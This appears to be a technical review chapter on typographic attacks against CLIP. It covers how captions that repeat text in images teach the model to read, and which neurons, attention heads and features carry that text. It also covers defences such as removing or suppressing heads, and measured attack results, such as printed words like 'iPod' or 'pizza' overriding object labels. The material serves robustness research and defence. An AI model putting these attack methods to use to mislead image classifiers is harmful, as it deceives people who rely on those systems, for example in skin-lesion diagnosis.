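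CC12M has less than half as much exact overlap as LAION, as one would expect if the CLIP filter favors parrot captions. But the two collections also differ in their other rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. MMC4 has even less overlap, although it was built partly with CLIP. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its longer texts, since three printed words make up a smaller share of a paragraph than of a product name.

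Painting out all text lowered the mean score on CC12M from 0.302 to 0.291. This fall is smaller than the one on LAION partly because the average includes the 63% of CC12M pictures that had no text to remove. For the pictures with text, the fall averages about 0.029, against 0.038 on LAION. CLIP evidently relies on text in CC12M pictures too, but the text matters in fewer of them.

### Training on selected pairs

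To test whether parrot captions teach CLIP to read, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections of 3 million or 12 million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B. Models trained on the same number of pairs had the same training settings. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for the models with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training pairs | 3 million | 12 million |
|---|---|---|
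| Random | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| Only pictures without text | 22.8% | 40.9% |
| Only pictures with text | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| Text, but no caption word repeated | 19.3% | 34.9% |
| Text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Text, every caption word repeated | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give 0.1% accuracy, so the models in the last row had learned very little about objects. Small vision transformers showed the same pattern, with 31.4% on 12 million random pairs, 37.0% without text and 12.9% with text only. Leaving out pictures with text also helped with far more training data. Cao and colleagues removed all such pictures from their 1.1 billion pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.7% to 70.8% with the same number of training steps. A random sample of about the same size as the filtered set gave 68.2%, so the gain did not come from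 seeing fewer pairs more often. A later section covers this filtering as a defence.

Lin and colleagues used the typed-word test again to measure reading. Models trained only on pictures with text read better than models trained on random pairs, and models trained on pictures without text read worst. With 3 million CC12M pairs, the ResNet-50 model scored 0.220 when trained on pictures with text, 0.186 on random pairs and 0.121 on pictures without text. The last score isn't zero partly because the text spotter misses some text. An unrelated picture and text can also have a similarity above zero, so 0.121 doesn't necessarily mean that the model could read.

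The same experiment shows that text in a picture does less harm if captions seldom repeat it. When models were trained only on pictures with text, ImageNet accuracy fell from 20.5% to 16.1% with CC12M data, while with LAION data it fell from 20.4% to 7.1%.

On LAION, raising the share of caption words required to appear in the image from 30% to 100% did not produce models that read text better. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions become shorter as this share rises. A caption can reach 100% only if every one of its words is in the picture, which is much more likely for a two-word caption than for a fifteen-word one. Selecting pairs by how much their CLIP scores fell when the text was painted out produced models that read better than selecting them by word overlap did.

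### Captions or pictures

In these selections, caption length and the kind of picture both vary with how often captions repeat the text in the image. Posters, book covers, advertisements and slides are full of text that captions repeat, while ImageNet consists of photographs of things. A model trained on book covers would do badly at recognizing dog breeds even if no caption repeated a title.

To separate the effect of text in images from the effect of captions that repeat it ("parrot captions"), Lin and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which every image contains text but no caption repeats it. The model scored within about a point of one trained on random data, and they conclude that parrot captions do more damage than the text itself. But selecting pairs this way also changes the kinds of pictures in the training data. For example, it usually keeps a holiday photograph with a watermark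 but excludes a book cover captioned with its title.

Maini and colleagues dealt with this problem by making their own pairs. They began with ImageNet photographs that still had their original web titles, and trained a small model on 180,000 of them. Then they added further pairs of one type at a time, using variants of the same source pairs, and measured accuracy on ten ImageNet categories. The number of training steps never changed. For each type they calculated the change in accuracy per million pairs added:

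| Added pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs |
|---|---|
| Photograph with its caption | +0.23 |
| The same, with unrelated words printed on it | +0.24 |
| The same, with its own title printed on it | +0.27 |
| Unrelated picture with the caption's title printed on it | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture, no words | −0.80 |

A printed title did no harm when the picture also showed what the caption described, but when the title was the only link between picture and caption, the pair was about as harmful as a mislabelled one. The steep fall in the LAION experiments is therefore probably due largely to pictures in which only the text matches the caption, and much less to repetition itself. This evidence comes from a very small experiment, with 600 training steps and a text encoder that another team had already trained, so the exact values may not carry over to models like OpenAI's.

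Maini and colleagues report, without giving figures, that when the training data contained no pairs that could be matched only by their text, the model easily learned to ignore printed words, even when they matched the caption. This fits the way the contrastive loss works, since a pair adds little to the training signal once the model can pick out the right caption by other means. In OpenAI's training, however, a batch of 32,768 pairs could easily contain several mugs, and the slogan on a mug would then help the model find the right caption even though the mug is visible. The fifth of LAION pairs that match by text alone may therefore account for most of how CLIP learns to read, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

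Captions may not be necessary for every part of reading. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image encoders of up to 7 billion parameters on two billion MetaCLIP pictures without captions, and trained CLIP models on the same pictures with captions. They then connected each encoder to a language model and tested it on questions about documents, charts and text in photographs. CLIP did better at small sizes, but the gap largely closed as the caption-free encoders grew, and closed fully at 7 billion parameters after training on 8 billion samples. Training on a larger share of pictures with text also helped the caption-free encoders.

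An encoder can therefore learn to distinguish letters and words just by seeing many of them. But an encoder trained only on pictures cannot learn to place an image of the word "iPod" near the text embedding of "iPod", because its training involves no text embeddings. In this test, the language model learned that connection afterwards, from question-and-answer examples. CLIP learns this connection from captions, and without it a word written in an image could not change a zero-shot label.

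### Recaptioned and newer data

LAION is the most common open source of image-text pairs for replications of CLIP, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The current edition, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) says the project released it as a safety revision after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material, a purpose that did not require removing parrot captions.

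A bigger change is recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for web pictures. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, did this for 1.3 billion pictures from DataComp, increasing the average caption from about 10 words to 49. Longer captions give a network many more details to match, such as colors, materials and positions, so it should depend less on printed words.

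The new captions still repeat text from the images. The caption for a photograph of a café includes the sign's text, "Cafe Van Gogh", and the caption for a slice of cake quotes the watermark in the corner, which few people would mention. The captioning model uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to encode images, so CLIP's ability to read text again affects the training data for later CLIP models, this time through the wording of captions.

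Web captions also remain in the mix, because models do worse without them. Li and colleagues varied the share of original captions during training and tested the resulting base-sized CLIP models:

| Share of original captions | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% |

They settled on 80% for their larger comparisons, which leaves most of the parrot captions in place. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) describes an earlier recipe that keeps the web captions with the highest CLIP scores and replaces the rest with generated ones. Lin and colleagues found that text was most dominant in the top-scoring 5% of LAION-2B pairs, so this recipe tends to keep the captions that most encourage CLIP to read text.

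## Which parts of the network carry the text

CLIP learns to read from training on web captions. Researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible in single units, in attention heads, and in combinations of activations that a second network learns to identify. The more convincing experiments then switch some of these parts off and check whether a written word in the image still changes the prediction.

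### Units that respond to a word and a thing

Goh and colleagues studied units in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet image encoders, mostly in the mid-sized RN50x4. For each unit, they collected the photographs that activated it most, generated pictures that activated it strongly, and tested which English words activated it when drawn as images. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit by looking through the photographs.

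Many other units, like the Spider-Man unit, respond to both words and things. The piggy-bank unit also responds to "$$$" and seems to stand for finance in general. A unit for yellow responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon" as well as to the color. Goh and colleagues call these units multimodal neurons, after cells that neuroscientists reported in the human brain in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

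Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 units. They judged 76% to have one recognizable theme and 18% to respond to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the other 6%. Because the sample was so small, the true share of units with a single theme could be from 64% to 88%.

A multimodal unit makes a word and an object interchangeable for the steps that follow it. If we ignore where things are in the picture, the score for a label is roughly

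$$\text{score} = \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the units, $t$ is the text embedding of the label and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For any one label, $Wt$ is a fixed list of weights, one per unit, so the top of the fraction is a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the finance unit has an activation of 5. It adds the same amount to the score for "piggy bank" whether the photograph shows a piggy bank or shows a dog with "$$$" written over it. OpenAI used this string to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

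The units that respond to the dog are still active in such a picture, so CLIP chooses the label that matches the word only if the units that respond to the word outweigh them. A few units can be enough. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier that used an average of only three units per ImageNet category, and its top five guesses included the right category for 56.4% of pictures.

They also tested part of this account by intervening in the network. For a range of emotion words, they raised the activation of the most relevant unit while the network processed a blank image, and the score for the word went up. The unit's activation is therefore enough to change the score, whatever caused it. The test doesn't show how the letters of a word activate the unit.

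CLIP can represent some information without a unit dedicated to it. OpenAI found that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but found no San Francisco unit. Many written words may also lack a dedicated unit, so examining units one at a time could miss much of what CLIP reads.

### Splitting the embedding into contributions from heads

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a vision transformer has an MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position without using the other positions. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the class token's vector instead of replacing it, so we can write the final vector as a sum:

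$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l} m_{l} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} c_{l,h,t}$$

Here $m_l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds, and $c_{l,h,t}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from position $t$. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) introduced this decomposition in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They could describe each head in words because the head contributions lie in the same space as the text embeddings. To do this, they searched for texts that accounted for most of the variation in the head's output. They labelled 64 heads in the late layers this way, and some had specific roles.

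Gandelsman and colleagues also found that the last few attention layers have a large direct effect on the final vector, as Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) note in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. A head's direct effect includes only what that head adds to the sum. An early head can also change what later heads receive, but this influence is counted in the later heads' terms. A method based on direct effects therefore tends to identify late layers even when early layers are necessary.

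OpenAI's ResNet encoders have a single attention layer, at the end, and one can split their output in a similar way. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) also divides each head's contribution among the units that feed into it, because CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, and each head has to handle several.

### When the written word reaches the class token

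In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tracked objects and written words through the layers of five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, which covers 100 ImageNet categories, and printed the name of a different category at a random place on each one, so every picture had both an object label and an attack word.

Two linear probes were trained on the class token's vector at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models.

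The word therefore becomes readable from the class token rather suddenly. CLIP may recognize it much earlier, in the vectors of the patches under the word, which the probes did not examine. Plausibly, earlier layers combine strokes into letters and words in these vectors, and a few heads then move the result to the class token. The 99% figure is for choosing among 100 known words, not for transcribing text.

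Both probes generally improved after attention layers and got worse after MLPs. The network's design suggests that the gains should come from attention, because an MLP cannot bring in information from the patches. The decline after MLPs is less obvious, but Hufe and colleagues suspect that MLPs compress the information or discard some of it. To check this on ViT-B, they counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token. The number mostly rose after attention and fell after MLPs, especially in layers 3 to 7, but layers 9 and 11 didn't fit the pattern.

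### Heads that attend to text

Hufe and colleagues next looked for the heads that do the moving. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little, and measured how much of each head's attention went there. If $A_{h,l,t}(x)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it updates the class token, then the typographic attention score is

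$$T_{h,l} = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,l,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,l,t}(x)}$$

The numerator sums over only the patches with text, and the denominator sums over all patches. Both exclude the class token's attention to itself. The text occupied the bottom two rows of patches. In ViT-L/14, two full rows are an eighth of the grid, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.125 per picture.

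Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word probe began its steep rise only after these heads. They are only candidates for carrying text, because the text was always at the bottom of the picture and a head that simply favors that area would also score high.

The head with the highest score in ViT-B was in layer 6, counting from zero. Its total attention to the image patches was higher for a randomly chosen picture with an added word than for a randomly chosen original 88.7% of the time. Some originals also drew a lot of attention, and Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in these. When there is no text, the head seems to attend to the class token instead, which they compare to an "attention sink" in language models.

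This suggested an experiment. For a chosen set of heads, Hufe and colleagues fixed the share of attention that the class token pays to itself at a value $\alpha$ and divided the rest among the patches in the original proportions:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\right]$$

where $A^{*}$ lists the original weights on the patches and $\lVert A^{*}\rVert$ is their sum. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to the class token, 0.3 to the patches with a note and 0.2 to the other patches. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the note gets 0.06 and the other patches get 0.04.

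The attacks became less effective as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 and more effective as it fell. (The paper's figure caption reverses the direction.) In one example, defending the model raised the probability of the correct label, "firearm", from 3.2% to 75.4%, while the probability of the written word, "banana", fell from 96.8% to 24.6%. This is causal evidence that these heads pass the attack word to the class token. But the test reduces everything the heads bring from the patches, so it can't show that they carry only text.

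### Removing heads one at a time

To build a defence, Hufe and colleagues set the contribution of selected heads to the class token to zero and left all the patch vectors alone. They chose the heads as follows:

1. Rank all heads by typographic attention score.
2. Try removing the next head on the list, and measure accuracy on the original photographs and on those with added words.
3. If accuracy on the pictures with words doesn't improve, put the head back. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
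4. If accuracy on the original photographs is now at least one percentage point below that of the unaltered model, stop without removing this head. Otherwise leave the head out and return to step 2.

The procedure needs labelled images but no training. With the full ImageNet-100 training set, it took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one H200 GPU. A much smaller random sample led to nearly the same heads.

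The table gives percentage accuracy on test pictures. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues also used a text detector to find the words and blurred them before passing the picture to CLIP.

| Model | Heads removed | Words added, original model | Words added, heads removed | Words added, then blurred | Change on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 |
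| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 |

The gains range from 16.74 to 22.06 points, and the loss on clean pictures is less than one point. Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1% of a model's heads, the figure for ViT-L. Their totals imply 12 heads per layer in every model, which is correct for ViT-B. But the standard versions of the larger models have 16, which would make the share for ViT-L about 7.6%.

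Dyslexify also improved accuracy on photographs of objects with real handwritten notes, although Hufe and colleagues had used printed words to choose the heads. Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, which has 1,000 such pictures. It rose by 9 to 31 points on Disentangling and by 15 to 22 on PAINT, but these figures are less precise because the sets have only 180 and 110 pictures. Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token for the label text, did much better than Dyslexify on Disentangling with ViT-L (82.8% against 60.6%) but worse on the other two sets.

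The one-point limit applied only to ImageNet-100, and some losses on other datasets were larger. ViT-L lost 1.74 points in classifying aircraft models and 1.17 in classifying dishes. Aircraft often have an airline's name or a registration painted on them, so some of the aircraft loss could come from losing useful text.

The models lost much of their ability to read. Hufe and colleagues tested them on IIIT5K, the set of words cropped from natural images, with a short list of candidate words for each picture. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-L's from 65.8% to 35.5%, while ViT-H lost only 12 points and ViT-G 14. The released models are therefore suitable only for tasks that don't require reading.

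Blurring beat removing heads in all five models, and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by no more than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues note that blurring requires running a text detector on every picture, whereas removing heads adds no computation once the search is over. The comparison also roughly indicates how much of the text's influence passes through the removed heads. In ViT-B, removing eight heads achieved 92% of the gain from blurring. In ViT-G, removing 29 heads achieved only 67%, so much of the word's effect must have reached the class token some other way. Removing heads fell furthest short of blurring in ViT-H and ViT-G, which also kept the most reading ability.

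Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around the defence. They consider this infeasible because attackers can't use gradients to optimize written words the way they can optimize pixels. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

### A model for skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also applied their method to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L adapted to photographs of skin lesions. A misleading label on such a photograph can make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. They repeated the search for heads with medical pictures from a collection called ISIC2019, and then tested the model on four sets:

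| Test set | Clean, original model | Clean, heads removed | Words added, original model | Words added, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

On the melanoma test, removing heads recovered 19.3 of the 22 points lost to the added words. It recovered a smaller part of the loss on BCN20k and HAM10k, which have eight and seven possible diagnoses and on which the model did poorly even without an attack. ISIC2019 includes pictures from both of these sets, so they are less independent than they appear.

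A related model for chest X-rays gave better results with the word probe than the lesion model did. Hufe and colleagues suggest this is because X-rays often contain printed markers, such as an "R" for the patient's right side. This would fit the evidence that CLIP models learn to read from text in their training images.

### Finding the heads without labels

The typographic attention score measures where a head looks, but not what it takes from there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, developed a score that combines the two. Let $v_j$ be the vector that a head would copy from patch $j$, and $A_j$ the attention it pays to that patch. For some direction $u$ in the head's output space, the strength of the output is $F(u) = \sum_j A_j\,(v_j \cdot u)$. If $s_j$ is the attention score of patch $j$ before the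 softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\left(v_j \cdot u - F(u)\right)$$

The derivative is positive when a patch contributes more to this direction than the head's weighted average, so extra attention to that patch would strengthen the output. Liu and colleagues average the positive values over the patches with text, do the same for the other patches, and divide the text average by the sum of the two averages. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 1, and 0.5 indicates no bias toward either group of patches.

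The direction that represents text in a head isn't known in advance, so the search draws many directions at random, 16 for every dimension of the head's output, and averages their scores. A random direction seldom lines up well with the right one, but a useful match is much more likely in a head's output than in the full vector because the output has far fewer dimensions. A head counts as a text head if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average for its layer. The search needs 1,280 pictures with text added near a randomly chosen edge, but no labels, and takes less than a minute per model.

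Liu and colleagues then set $\alpha$ to 1 in the selected heads, so that the class token receives nothing from the patches through them. Altering 15 heads in ViT-H raised its accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. With a stricter threshold, they altered only four heads and accuracy still rose to 66.5%, more than half of the improvement from altering 15.

The same group later trained a network to learn a dictionary of directions for each head (Liu, Ye and colleagues, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026). For each direction, they collected the pictures that activate it and measured how similar those pictures are in CLIP's embedding space. Pictures that activate a mallard direction are similar because they all show ducks, while those that activate a text direction may have nothing in common except some lettering. A head whose directions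 mostly activate on dissimilar pictures is therefore probably a text head. In the late layers, this measure mostly agreed with the attention-based score.

They also made the defence conditional, so that it suppresses a selected head only if the head's output to the class token is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. In ViT-bigG, suppressing the heads on every picture had lowered the score on clean pictures by 2.9 points, and the conditional version lowered it by 0.4.

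The table compares average accuracy over the five models, in percent. The dictionary rows use the method based on picture similarity.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify, as published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Dictionary, always active | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 80.5 |
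| Dictionary, conditional | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 81.4 |

The newer methods are clearly better only on Disentangling, and the ranking varies by model. In ViT-L, for example, Dyslexify scored 76.4% on PAINT and random directions scored 68.9%. The conditional version is somewhat less robust but keeps accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged.

### Switching off learned features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few features chosen from a large collection, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Joseph and colleagues expanded the 768 numbers at each position in ViT-B/32 into 49,152 possible features.

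One study looked for the features for text by comparing ImageNet-100 pictures with and without an added word. It kept the features whose average activation was clearly higher with the word, then added features that pointed in similar directions. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Setting them to zero raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

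Joseph and colleagues report in their abstract that middle layers worked best for separating one kind of information from another. That finding comes from experiments on hair color in portraits. For written words, they used only the last layer, so their results don't show whether text would be easier to remove at an earlier one.

### How far the methods agree

All these methods can weaken typographic attacks by acting on late layers. This is limited evidence that text is located there, because most of the searches covered only those layers. In both of their papers, Liu and colleagues chose heads from only the last 20% of layers, partly because Gandelsman and colleagues had found that late layers matter most. Hufe and colleagues ranked heads from the whole network and found the highest scores in the second half, which is the best evidence for a late location.

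Even so, it is uncertain exactly which heads carry the text. The top-ranked head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12. Liu and colleagues' random-direction method could not have selected this head, because it selects only from the last 20% of layers, which in ViT-B is two or three. Yet with ViT-B it did slightly better than Dyslexify on all three sets of handwritten notes, so the defence apparently doesn't require removing the most text-focused head. The location of text heads also varies with model size. In Liu and colleagues' scores for the last half of the layers, text heads were spread fairly evenly in ViT-B/16, but ViT-H/14 had a gap from layer 22 to layer 26.

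*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) gives evidence that earlier layers are also involved. Its defence, which adjusts pathways that carry text, reduced the success rate of attacks with large words from 39.1% to 2.8%. Adjusting early layers also helped, while random adjustments didn't show the same pattern. These results are compatible with the layer probes if early layers process the text in the patches and later heads carry the result to the class token, since intervening at either stage would then weaken the attack.

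Removing a head also doesn't prove that it only reads text. If each head handles several concepts, removing one may damage abilities that ImageNet-100 doesn't test, such as telling similar aircraft apart. Setting a head's output to zero can also disturb later layers, because they seldom or never received such an input during training. Gradually shifting attention to the class token is gentler, and it led to the same conclusion about the heads that Hufe and colleagues selected.

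Dyslexify removes text only from what those heads write to the class token. The patch vectors can still contain the text, and language models attached to an image encoder often use those vectors.

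## How written words change a zero-shot classification

In the worked example, the picture of the apple without its note had a similarity of 0.26 with "apple" and 0.23 with "iPod", and "apple" got about 95% of the probability. If adding the note lowers the similarity with "apple" to 0.24 and raises the similarity with "iPod" to 0.27, the scaled scores become 24 and 27. "iPod" then leads by 3 and gets about 95% of the probability.

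The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two similarities, which the note has changed by 0.06. Smaller changes would have these effects:

| Change in the difference | "apple" minus "iPod" | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03 | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.04 | −0.01 | 27% |
| 0.06 | −0.03 | 5% |

Text in a picture can plausibly cause a change of this size. When Lin and colleagues painted out the text in web pictures, similarity to the captions fell by about 0.03 more than when they painted over other areas. Gizmodo reported that CLIP's confidence in the wrong answer for OpenAI's photograph with the note was higher than its confidence in the right answer had been without the note.

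The similarity with "apple" can fall even if the encoder still detects the fruit perfectly well. As a simplified model, suppose the word adds a vector $v$ to the picture's embedding $x$, and CLIP scales the sum back to length 1. The new similarity with a label's embedding $t$ is

$$\frac{x\cdot t + v\cdot t}{\lVert x+v\rVert}$$

Suppose $v$ has a length of 0.42 and is at right angles to $x$, and $v \cdot t$ is 0 for "apple" and 0.063 for "iPod". The sum $x + v$ has a length of about 1.085. After dividing by this length, the similarity to "apple" falls from 0.26 to 0.24, and the similarity to "iPod" rises from 0.23 to 0.27. The embedding still contains all the information about the apple that was in $x$, but this information makes up a smaller part of it. The example is simplified, because a real note also covers some of the fruit and a real network does not simply add the word to the picture.

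### The word has to match a label

In this model, the division affects all labels equally, so the word can change their order only if $v \cdot t$ is larger for some labels than for others. If the labels are "apple", "pear" and "banana", a note with "iPod" on it may therefore leave the order unchanged. It might even help "apple", because Apple made the iPod.

A written word can change the classification even if it isn't identical to a label. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tested many variations on single pictures, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as labels. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, in one case with over 98% confidence. It also chose "bee" when the word was "beetle", which is not a label by itself. Several labels contain "beetle", such as "dung beetle", so the letters "bee" and "beetle" share may have mattered more than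 the meaning.

Some of their other results fit the same explanation. The word "web", drawn with cobwebs around it, was classified as "web site", not as anything related to spiders. On a photograph of a purse, the names of other kinds of bag, such as "sleeping bag", overrode the picture, but the word "bag" alone left the prediction at "purse". The last result makes sense if "bag" supports "purse" about as well as it supports the other bags. Each variation was tested on only one picture, so these results are only suggestive.

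### Eight copies of one word

Goh and colleagues first attached handwritten labels with the wrong names to household objects and found that CLIP's classification of the photographs often changed. They treated these results as a proof of concept because they had tested too few objects to estimate how often such an attack works.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" measures how often printed words change a classification. A program printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures, always in the same places and the same font. RN50x4, the ResNet model whose single units the paper also studies, then classified the results. An attack succeeded if the model ranked the target label first and had not already done so for the original picture.

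They found effective words in two ways. Some came from looking at what activated individual units, which is how "$$$" came to stand for a piggy bank. Others, including "rifle", "pizza" and "iPod", came from a search through the short names among ImageNet's own categories. The table gives four of the attacks:

| Printed text | Target label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
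| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The number of copies, their positions and the font were the same throughout, so the choice of word and target must account for most of the difference between 95% and 36%. Part of the reason may be competition between similar labels, since ImageNet has other sharks besides the great white and several kinds of cat besides the Siamese. If "meow" makes CLIP label a picture as a tabby, that counts as a failure here, even though the word has changed the prediction. The rates are also higher than an arbitrary word would produce, because Goh and colleagues had searched for words that worked.

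One example is a photograph of a chihuahua. Without text, the model gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% and spread much of the rest over other dog breeds. When the word "pizza" was added to the photograph eight times, the model gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. For an image of a meerkat covered with the word "iPod", it gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

The success rates in the table are for linear probes, not for zero-shot classification. A probe doesn't use the text encoder, so it doesn't compare the picture with the text "waste container". Zero-shot success rates could be higher or lower. Chelsea Voss, who carried out this part of the project, confirmed that the attacks worked with both kinds of classifier, and also found attacks on the zero-shot classifier outside the automated set-up.

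### The Stroop effect

Goh and colleagues compared these errors with the Stroop effect, in which people name the ink color of a word more slowly and make more mistakes when the word names a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of such words, with color names as labels, and its error rate was very high.

*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures of color names written in colored ink on a white background. CLIP chose the color the word named in 81.1% of the pictures, the ink color in about 17%, and a color that matched neither in 2.2%.

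The comparison with people is limited in two ways. A person can take more time over a difficult picture and usually still gets it right, whereas CLIP performs the same computation for every picture, so any conflict can appear only in its scores. People also know which question they are answering, but CLIP receives a list of labels, and a picture of the word "red" in blue ink is a fair match for both a text about red and a text about blue. The 81% is therefore good evidence that the word is usually the stronger cue, but it is harder to interpret as an error rate. Still, rewording the label text to make the question clearer did not remove the preference for the word.

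The preference also depends on how legible the word is. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP chose the written color when the type was heavy and the contrast was strong. It chose the ink color when the contrast was low or the letters were so large that they extended past the edge of the image.

Invented words gave mixed results in the same experiments. In one test, they shifted CLIP's choices toward the ink color, as expected if they had no meaning to compete with it. In a control with the string "zarp", however, CLIP ignored the color and chose the label text closest to the string. These results would be compatible if only the control's label list contained a label that resembled the string, since a similar spelling is enough for CLIP to choose a label.

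### How often a single word is enough

The most thorough early measurements for zero-shot classification come from Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*. They used 274 photographs from neuroscience studies of object recognition and 150 words, of which 12 named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". They printed each word in the middle of a separate copy of each photograph, in red letters with a white border, which made 41,100 pictures. The words were small enough to leave most of the object visible.

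OpenAI's ViT-B/32 then classified each picture using either the 12 broad labels or the 138 specific ones. Lemesle and colleagues measured how often the word changed the prediction and how often the new label matched the word. When the word and the labels differed in specificity, a related label counted as a match, as when the word "dog" changed the prediction from "food" to "animal". Multiplying the two rates gives the targeted success rate in the last column.

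| Labels | Printed word | Prediction changed | New label agreed with the word | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broad | broad | 92.8% | 99.3% of changes | 92% |
| specific | specific | 74.0% | 93.5% of changes | 69% |
| specific | broad | 41.2% | 45.7% of changes | 19% |
| broad | specific | 28.3% | 36.3% of changes | 10% |

A single word was enough to change the classification in most cases if the word was on the list. If it wasn't, the success rate fell sharply, and most of the remaining changes had no clear connection with the word. Tests on five more of OpenAI's encoders, four of them ResNets, gave similar results.

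Some of these unrelated changes probably have nothing to do with reading. Lemesle and colleagues also printed meaningless strings on the photographs:

| Printed string | Prediction changed |
|---|---|
| animal | 57.7% |
| alipil | 28.5% |
| atipol | 26.6% |
| mzwxnmsczp | 18.2% |

Adding ten letters that spell nothing still changed about 18% of the predictions, perhaps because the letters covered part of the object or made the picture look like a poster. An untargeted success rate includes such changes, so it overstates how much a word's meaning influences CLIP. In the last row of the previous table, subtracting the targeted successes from all the changes also leaves 18%. The two figures may have come from different label lists, so the exact match is probably a coincidence, but their similarity suggests that any lettering changes roughly this share of predictions, whatever it spells.

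The two pronounceable strings, which a program had derived from "animal", changed more predictions than the random letters did. CLIP may have partly recognized "animal" in them, or it may respond more strongly to anything that looks like a word.

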